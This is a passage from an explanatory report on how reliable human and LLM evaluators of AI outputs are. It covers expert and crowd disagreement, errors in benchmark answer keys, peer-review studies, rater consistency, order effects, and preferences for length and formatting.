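A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Suppose evaluators are normally right 75% of the time. If 5% of them choose at random instead, accuracy falls to about 73.8%. If that 5% try to pick the worse answer and succeed 75% of the time, accuracy falls to 72.5%. Either way, majority votes would remove most of the damage as long as such people were few and scattered.

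Verdicts copied from an AI could be harder to remove. Several contractors who consult the same model are likely to repeat its mistakes, so a majority vote can confirm a mistake instead of correcting it. They would also agree with each other more often, and a buyer who judges quality by agreement would think quality had improved.

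## Do experts judge better than non-experts?

Hiring experts can make labels much more accurate when the questions have a known answer. On GPQA, the graduate science test described earlier, experts scored almost twice as high as skilled non-experts. If the non-experts judged answers by solving the questions themselves and their errors were independent, matching one expert would take a majority vote of nearly 40 of them. If most of them shared a misconception, adding more voters would not correct it.

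Developers more often ask evaluators which of two answers is better, and such pairs rarely have gold labels. Experts and non-experts give different verdicts, but experts also differ widely among themselves.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts needed a graduate degree in the relevant field. The dataset's creators assumed that people within each group would not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested that assumption and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

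A group of two has no majority when its members disagree, so the share of pairs on which experts and crowdworkers name opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling splits. Jha therefore concentrates on the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In the other disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because pairs that don't split either group are probably easier than the rest.

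Some of these reversals would occur even if experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable. Suppose all four people come from the same group, each picks the better answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they are split at random into two teams of two, the teams will name opposite winners on 11% of the answer pairs where both teams are unanimous. The 9.2% rate is therefore not enough to establish that expertise changes verdicts. Jha also found a similar rate between two groups with some claim to expertise. In human votes from MT-Bench, a 2023 chatbot benchmark, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons where neither group was split.

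Jha's tests of LLM judges give better evidence of a real difference. Three judges agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Jha first attributed this to noise in the labels, which should have produced the largest gap for the most consistent judge. That judge had the smallest gap, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possible explanation, which Jha could not test, is that developers had trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences. Developers who report how often a judge agrees with humans should also report whether those humans were experts or crowdworkers.

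None of these results shows which group was right. If two experts choose A and two crowdworkers choose B, the experts may have noticed a false statement in B, or they may prefer A's more technical style.

### Why rankings can survive

Jha ranked the six models by average win rate, once with expert labels and once with crowd labels, and got the same order both times. A model's win rate averages thousands of comparisons, and reversed labels can cancel out. For example, if switching evaluator groups reverses 92 of a model's 1,000 results, 50 in its favor and 42 against it, its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points.

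The reversals in MultiPref only partly cancelled out. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so models with similar win rates could easily swap ranks. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons and rebuilt both rankings, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples.

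When a ranking includes more models, their win rates tend to be closer together. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, Jha estimates an 86% chance that changing the evaluators would change the rank of at least one model. With twenty models, the chance is above 99.9%. These estimates assume that the changes in win rates are roughly normally distributed and independent across models, which Jha could check on only six models. Real rankings often have models bunched closely together, which would make a change in rank even more likely.

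A reward model learns from individual labels, and Jha conjectures that the disagreement affects it more than it affects a ranking. The size of the effect should depend on whether the reversals are random. If experts consistently mark down legal advice that crowdworkers don't recognize as outdated, a reward model trained on the experts' labels will learn something different from one trained on the crowdworkers' labels.

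### Doctors judging medical answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test, scores models' answers to health questions against written criteria. Each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or referring an urgent case to emergency care, and adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). To check the scoring, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these decisions from 186 physicians.

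The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and nearly every case had only two physicians. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on 65% of cases. Their actual agreement of about 78% therefore gives a kappa of just under 0.4. OpenAI reported lower agreement, between 55% and 75%, probably because it used a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones.

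Borgohain and Mariathas did not find that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own specialty, as they should if specialist knowledge settled these questions. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person received, so they could have missed a real effect. Leaving out the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 points, so a few outliers didn't cause it.

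Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged requests that were ambiguous or lacked context. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases from those requests, compared with 13.2% where the tags indicated no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain but the request was clear. A more specialized doctor still can't know what a patient left out, and may make a different assumption about it than a colleague would. But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from particular combinations of answer and criterion, or from chance, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice.

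### Errors in expert answer keys

Researchers often rely on experts for gold labels, so experts' mistakes can end up in the answer key. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organization. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags.

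The final count was higher, with errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which describes the corrected set released on June 12. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect solver could have scored at most 58%.

A faulty answer key also distorts measurements of human evaluators. Suppose an expert and the key are each right on 90% of questions, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give different answers. The expert's measured accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the measured error rate will be almost twice the true one. The expert may then look worse than someone who shares the key's errors.

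Software tests can fail in a similar way. SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a description of a change that developers had already made to a real project, then runs tests on the code the model writes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for the earlier benchmark. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

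An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed.

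Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Others checked too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, models must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were lax.

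OpenAI's explanation for the faults is that the original developers wrote the descriptions and tests to collaborate with each other, often after long discussions. A test that checks one developer's solution may reject another that works equally well. Because the developers weren't writing an answer key, they could have been excellent programmers and still produced a poor one.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

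Scientific journals have relied on expert evaluators for much longer than AI developers have. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. *Peer review*, a *BMJ* editorial (Smith, 1997), reports that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' identities from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

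Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, repeated the exercise with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training between papers, which had only slight effects.

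These reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. The labelers described earlier, who looked for deliberate flaws in short summaries, found 27%. The rates are similar partly by coincidence, since a medical trial is harder to assess than a summary, but the comparison shows how much people with professional experience can miss.

One serious flaw can be enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list six more, and the counts may understate what reviewers noticed. Schroter and colleagues' results on decisions are more worrying. The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

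Journals usually ask several people to review a paper. If each reviewer finds 25% of the errors, and every error is equally easy to find, three independent reviewers will together find 58%. But suppose half of the errors are obvious enough for 45% of reviewers to notice, and the other half are so subtle that only 5% do. Each reviewer still finds 25% on average, but three will together find only 49%, and most of the errors they miss will be subtle. Adding reviewers with the same background helps least with errors that background doesn't prepare them to notice.

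Planted errors may differ from those that authors make, but *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real clinical trial reports in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting. Subject knowledge may also be the wrong kind of expertise for finding some of these errors. According to *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology. Editors' ratings are also human judgments, but the finding suggests that an AI developer who hires a cardiologist to assess a summary of a heart trial may also need someone who can assess the trial's methods.

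### Committees, essays and biopsies

Many other studies have measured whether experts agree, without planting errors. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* cites studies that found low correlations between reviewers' decisions on grants, journal articles and conference papers. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, twice had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. In 2014, the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported that in 2021 the committees disagreed on 23%, and that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process.

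These figures fit together because each committee rejected most papers. If two committees each accept 25 papers out of 100 and disagree on 24, each has accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, which is about half of its list. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up the papers from the first experiment and found that reviewers' scores had some correlation with later citations among rejected papers but none among accepted ones. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result suggests that expert evaluators of AI outputs may be more useful for removing bad answers than for choosing between two strong ones.

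Teachers' grades vary too. In Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), 53 readers from several professions, including English teachers, scientists and lawyers, sorted 300 student essays into nine grades, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different grades. A few unusual opinions among so many readers can produce a wide spread, but the typical correlation between two readers was also low, at 0.31. Some of that variation was a matter of taste, as with the poems in the first section.

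Pathology leaves less room for taste. Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, and a patient's treatment depends on their diagnosis. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of how reliably pathologists classify breast tissue, singles out a 2015 study by Elmore and colleagues for its size. In that study, 115 American pathologists each read 60 slides from a collection of 240 biopsies, and their diagnoses matched a reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time.

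Agreement with the reference depended on the diagnosis. It was 96% for invasive cancer and 87% for harmless tissue, but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. The collection contained more atypia than pathologists usually see, which lowered the overall figure. Pathologists also had just one slide per biopsy and could not ask for a second opinion. They underestimated the seriousness of atypia more often than they overestimated it, although the review reports that they classified 17.1% of atypia cases as ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts.

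Experience helped somewhat. Pathologists who read at least twenty breast cases a week matched the reference 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Three internationally recognized specialists set the reference, and they had all agreed on only 75% of the biopsies before they discussed the rest. A pathologist who differed from the reference on a borderline case may therefore have been right. Pathologists also don't agree reliably with themselves on such cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same slides twice and repeated their diagnosis of atypia 53% of the time.

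### When expertise is reliable

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in professional judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgments were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that available cues predict what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. Chess meets both conditions, while long-range political forecasting meets neither. They also concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, and that people can be skilled at one part of their job but not at another.

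AI outputs satisfy the first condition only in part. A wrong drug dose is wrong whichever model wrote it, and a pharmacist has probably seen the correct one many times. But cues to a model's reliability can change with each new version. An evaluator may learn to spot one model's invented references by their implausible titles, but the next model may invent plausible ones. Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to make errors that were harder to identify, which suggests that some cues become less useful as models improve.

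Feedback is usually worse. A physician who approves a chatbot's advice never learns what happened to a patient who followed it. The evaluator of a legal memo doesn't see it tested in court. Someone who checks code can run tests on it and get results in seconds, but the tests may be wrong, as the audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed. A weekly quality score, like the one a Telus worker described, comes late and may not identify which judgments were mistaken. The commercial platform in Epping and colleagues' experiment came closer to meeting the second condition. When users judged images with known answers, it told them right away whether they were correct.

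Experts can check an answer instead of relying on intuition. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, and a doctor can look up a guideline. Checking still requires knowledge, but it needs less feedback from earlier cases because the expert can compare the answer with something other than their own impression. It also takes time, and an expert who gets three minutes per answer may have to rely on intuition developed in a different job, such as treating patients or writing software.

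A buyer can test whether hiring experts is worth the cost by mixing answers with known errors into the work of experts and non-experts. Immediate feedback on those answers could also help the experts learn how a particular model fails. The method is weakest on the hardest questions, where the answer key comes from other experts. If the key is as faulty as FrontierMath's original one, experts who trust the feedback could learn to repeat the key's mistakes.

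## Would another evaluator, or another question, give a different verdict?

Many labels in training data come from one person who saw one version of a question once. When researchers show two people the same pair of answers, they typically choose the same one 60% to 80% of the time. The few studies in which one person judges the same pair twice suggest that part of this disagreement comes from people whose own choices would vary if they were asked again. The form of the question can also change the verdict.

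### Agreement between people

Agreement rates have changed little since the early RLHF projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), labelers who compared summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. A second group of contractors, who had not taken the project's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test apparently did not select people who judge alike.

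In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other, and the researchers had largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

Among newer datasets, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average, and all three agreed on 57.8%.

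Suppose that on every pair each evaluator independently picks the more popular answer with probability p. Two evaluators agree if both pick it or neither does:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72% then means that each evaluator picks the more popular answer about 83% of the time. The researchers who collected the report comparisons treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. But a model that always picked the more popular report would match a single expert about 83% of the time, because only the expert's choice would vary. The researchers' own model reached 65.7%, so it had more room to improve than they suggest.

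Agreement also depends on the material. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed, though discussion can make people defer to each other as well as correct mistakes. Agreement among the experts who compared research reports was higher on law and regulation (kappa of 0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

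Kappa is a poor measure of reliability when nearly every verdict is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. The annotators may have been excellent, but one rejection in 200 pairs is too few to show whether they would notice the same faults.

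### Mistakes, unclear requests and differences in values

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why annotators disagree. They studied MultiPref (described in the previous section) and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators favored different ones, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. They then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted likely causes, often several for one pair.

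| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. An annotator who picks the shorter answer may value brevity, or may not have finished the longer one. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa of about 0.6).

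Evaluators can disagree because a request is unclear or because their values differ. In one HelpSteer2 request, the user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other imitated its command prompt. Two annotators with identical tastes could disagree about these answers because they guessed differently about what the user wanted, and one more sentence from the user would settle it. Another request in the samples asked how to physically discipline a pet, and clarifying the request would not settle whether a model should explain that.

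Evaluators can also interpret the criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply their own meaning consistently for months, so asking them the same question again would not reveal the difference. A developer could find it by asking them to explain their choices, and fix it by defining the word.

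*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into features of the data, the task and the annotator, and distinguishes systematic variation from random variation. A model can learn systematic variation, such as one group of users preferring short answers, but a majority vote on a question of values only shows which group had more evaluators.

In PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, the people who asked the questions also rated the answers, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. Broukhim and colleagues had outsiders rate answers from 100 of these conversations, and the outsiders' average rating for text was within half a point of the original users' on a 100-point scale. But similar averages can hide large differences on single answers, since an outsider who rates one answer 20 points higher than the user did and another 20 points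 lower still matches the user's average. Broukhim and colleagues also left out the conversations that PRISM's creators designed to be controversial, where values should matter most.

### How many evaluators an item needs

Broukhim and colleagues also measured how reliable the ratings become as more people rate each answer. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or from chance. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

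k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

They found an r of 0.241 for written answers and 0.312 for the same answers read aloud by a speech program. The formula then gives:

| Raters per answer | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Broukhim and colleagues describe reliability as poor with one rater, moderate with three or four, and, with about nine, good for audio and nearly good for text. Reliability here means the consistency of the ratings, not their accuracy.

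Some pairs of answers need fewer raters than others. When an LLM gave the two answers very different ratings, a single rater picked the same winner as the whole panel on 76% to 78% of prompts. When the LLM's ratings were closest, that fell to 49% to 52%, about chance. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters for the clear pairs and three for the rest, though this assumes that the LLM doesn't confidently make the same mistakes as the raters.

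An LLM can predict an average human rating better than a typical person does, even if its judgment is no better. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 reached 0.58 with the workers' average. Each worker's rating contains that person's own quirks and lapses, which lower its agreement with an average that smooths out everyone else's.

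*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best way to use a fixed number of labels in tests that compare models. The researchers drew on five datasets in which several people had labeled each item, for example as toxic or not, to simulate a set of human labels and the answers of two models. Model A's answers followed the same pattern as the humans', and model B was worse by a known amount. The researchers then varied the number of items and the number of raters per item, and checked when a statistical test could reliably tell that A was better.

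For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, and the reliable design with the fewest labels almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that most researchers use one to five. The best design depends on what the test measures. If it only checks whether a model matches the majority, adding items usually helps more than adding raters. If it checks whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion, it needs many raters to distinguish a comment that six in ten people call toxic from one that nine in ten do, because both have the same majority label.

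The number of raters needed per item rises further when a simulation accounts for each rater judging many items. Someone who is harsh about one comment is probably harsh about the next, so a hundred ratings from ten people contain less information than a hundred from a hundred people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, for one scoring method, accounting for this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in a dataset of chatbot safety ratings.

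Training labels involve a different trade-off because a reward model can average over similar pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeler. For the same money, a developer could instead get single labels on three times as many pairs. None of these simulations tested which approach produces a better reward model.

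### The same person twice

Asking evaluators the same question twice helps show whether their disagreements come from stable differences between them or from inconsistency in each person's choices. Suppose two evaluators agree on 72% of pairs. If each repeats 95% of their own choices, most of their disagreement reflects stable differences. If each repeats only 72%, they may have the same tastes but apply them inconsistently.

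In a small retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants repeated only 68% of their earlier choices (51 of 75). They had compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their first choices. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better".

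With 75 judgments from ten people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The score also counts a switch from a preference to a tie as a change, so guessing would score below 50%. But the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences, which should have made it easier to be consistent. They responded by testing their models only on the strong preferences. Bai and colleagues had also dropped comparisons with the weakest preference. This gives cleaner labels, but a model tested only on clear cases may do worse on close ones.

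Ghafouri and colleagues claim more broadly that many responses in RLHF data don't reflect a stable preference. They looked for pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart out of 100. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is.

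Both figures are less reliable than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average difference of 23.7 points across all the PRISM pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by about 60 on average, but the inconsistent exact repeats differed by only 35. One of the figures may be wrong or cover a different set of pairs.

The PluriHarms rating pairs came from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those the researchers thought one request was worse than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" rating pairs came from people who rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, as they should have.

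The three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent give a better measure. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to explain such results. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Researchers call answers from people without an opinion non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they have reasons for their answer but might have different ones next time.

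Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person scored exact repeats at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference. The 57% is therefore a share of inconsistent repeats, not of all labels. In one case, someone rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. Inattention could produce the same scores. They reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, but someone can pass a check and stop reading later.

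Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential finding is that inconsistency may not average out. The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated requests as 13.2 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The scale itself could explain some of this link, because a person who scores almost every request above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Strict raters would therefore look steadier even if they paid no more attention. Ghafouri and colleagues have not shown that removing the less consistent annotators gives a better reward model.

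### Order

People given two answers one after the other tend to favor the second. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, the second answer scored 2.6 points higher out of 100, and the effect did not clearly differ between text and audio. When people declared a winner, the gap between the two answers averaged 42 points for text and 28 for audio, so an order effect this small should change few verdicts except on close pairs.

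The effect of answer order may disappear when both answers are on the screen together. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time in data with randomized positions. Some individuals could still favor the first answer and others the second, with their preferences canceling out in the total.

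LLM judges did worse on the same data. All three models tested favored the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing each answer first in half of the comparisons. Suppose evaluators compare models X and Y on 1,000 requests. They decide 900 on merit, and X wins 540 of those. In the other 100, the answers are so close that evaluators pick whichever came second. Without an order effect, they would have picked each model 50 times, so X's win rate should be 59%.

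| Order | X's wins on merit | X's wins on close pairs | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 540 | 0 | 54% |
| X always second | 540 | 100 | 64% |
| Half each way | 540 | 50 | 59% |

Counterbalancing gives the right average, but order still determined all 100 labels on the close pairs. About 50 of them differ from what the evaluator would otherwise have chosen, and these errors add noise to the reward model's training data.

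Graded scores can be corrected for order effects in a way that a bare choice cannot. If someone gives the first answer 71 and the second 72, subtracting the average order effect of 2.6 from the second score puts the first answer ahead. Broukhim and colleagues recommend graded scores for audio partly for this reason. Agreement on the raw choices in their data was near zero, which they blame on counterbalancing, but much of the disagreement comes from coding each choice by position. Two people who preferred the same answer after hearing the pair in opposite orders were counted as disagreeing.

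### Anchors and suggested answers

Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number or answer on a later judgment. Preference studies guard against it more often than they measure it. PRISM hid the numbers on its rating slider to reduce anchoring, as did Broukhim and colleagues, but neither study tested whether visible numbers would have changed the ratings.

Suggestions from an AI could be a stronger anchor. For *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, students read a list of each request's key features, some written by Claude 3 Opus, before choosing an answer. They agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. The shared list may have raised these rates by directing everyone to the same features, whether or not those were the right ones. To measure the effect, researchers could give half of the evaluators a list that omits an important feature. The engineers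 in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro avoided this problem by forming their own opinions first.

### Ties, scales and what the question asks

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. Suppose two evaluators both see a tie on the same 18% of pairs and agree on all the others. If the form doesn't allow ties and they choose at random on those pairs, they will agree on 91% of pairs overall. They may instead choose by length or position, which would raise their agreement but make the labels less informative.

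People can reverse their preference when the form of the question changes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher rating. MultiPref's annotators compared answers, while HelpSteer2's scored each answer separately. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed somewhat more, with a kappa of 0.39 compared with 0.27. But the two projects also used different annotators, requests and answers, so these figures don't show that separate scoring caused the higher agreement.

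Splitting a question can help more than changing its scale. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. An overall verdict requires each person to decide how much helpfulness a safety risk is worth, and people weigh the two differently. With separate labels, the developer has to make that trade-off, but can make it openly and in the same way for every pair.

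Whether people read or hear two answers can change which one they prefer, even when the words and the question stay the same. Broukhim and colleagues compared average ratings from people who read the answers and people who heard them. The two groups preferred the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts. Many of these pairs were close, and the groups agreed more often when the winner was clear. Listeners also gave less credit for length, perhaps because they could not skim. Developers who train voice assistants on preferences for written answers may therefore be teaching them what readers prefer.

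## Which surface features sway evaluators?

Answers tend to win comparisons when they are longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable to the user, and people notice fewer factual errors in answers that sound confident. These preferences can be justified, since a longer answer may be more complete and the user an answer agrees with may be right. To separate bias from a preference for better answers, researchers can rewrite answers so that one feature changes and the content stays the same. They can also run regressions on existing votes to estimate how each feature is related to an answer's chance of winning when the answers are otherwise similar. Rewriting gives stronger evidence, but most of the large studies rely on regression.

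### Length

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons, preferred answers were on average 8.7% longer than rejected ones for general requests, 19.4% longer for code and 3.6% longer in the multilingual part. These averages don't show why people chose the longer answers, because longer code, for instance, may handle more cases. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues had already found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones.

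LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features tested. Between two evenly matched models, an answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in length would win about 56% of votes, compared with about 51% for the same advantage in lists, headers or bold text.

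A newer analysis found a smaller effect. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, which turns an even chance into 52%. French voters may care just as much about length, though, since the two analyses measured its effect differently. LMSYS divided the difference in length by the two answers' total length, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the absolute difference. They also controlled for other features that change with length, such as the share of unique words, which may have absorbed part of the effect.

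Rewriting answers to a different length doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because it can change their content, a problem that *JudgmentBench* (2026) acknowledges in its own test. Evaluators probably give longer answers some credit for text they barely read, since de Langis and colleagues' participants skipped more words toward the end of a response. But in an experiment described below, ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

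### Formatting

Preferred answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference* had more headings, bold text and words. These features tend to occur together, so a test of one partly measures the others. The table shows how much this matters, using Zilinskas and colleagues' estimates of the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
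|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The last estimate for lists could easily be due to chance. Bold text still had the largest effect, but an 11% increase in the odds only raises a 50% chance to about 53%. Some of this effect may be deserved, since bold text and headers can help readers find what they need. We can't tell how much from the votes, because nobody saw the same answer with and without the formatting.

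Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the Chatbot Arena analysis to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. The same difficulty applies, since Arena acknowledges that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

### Fluency and vocabulary

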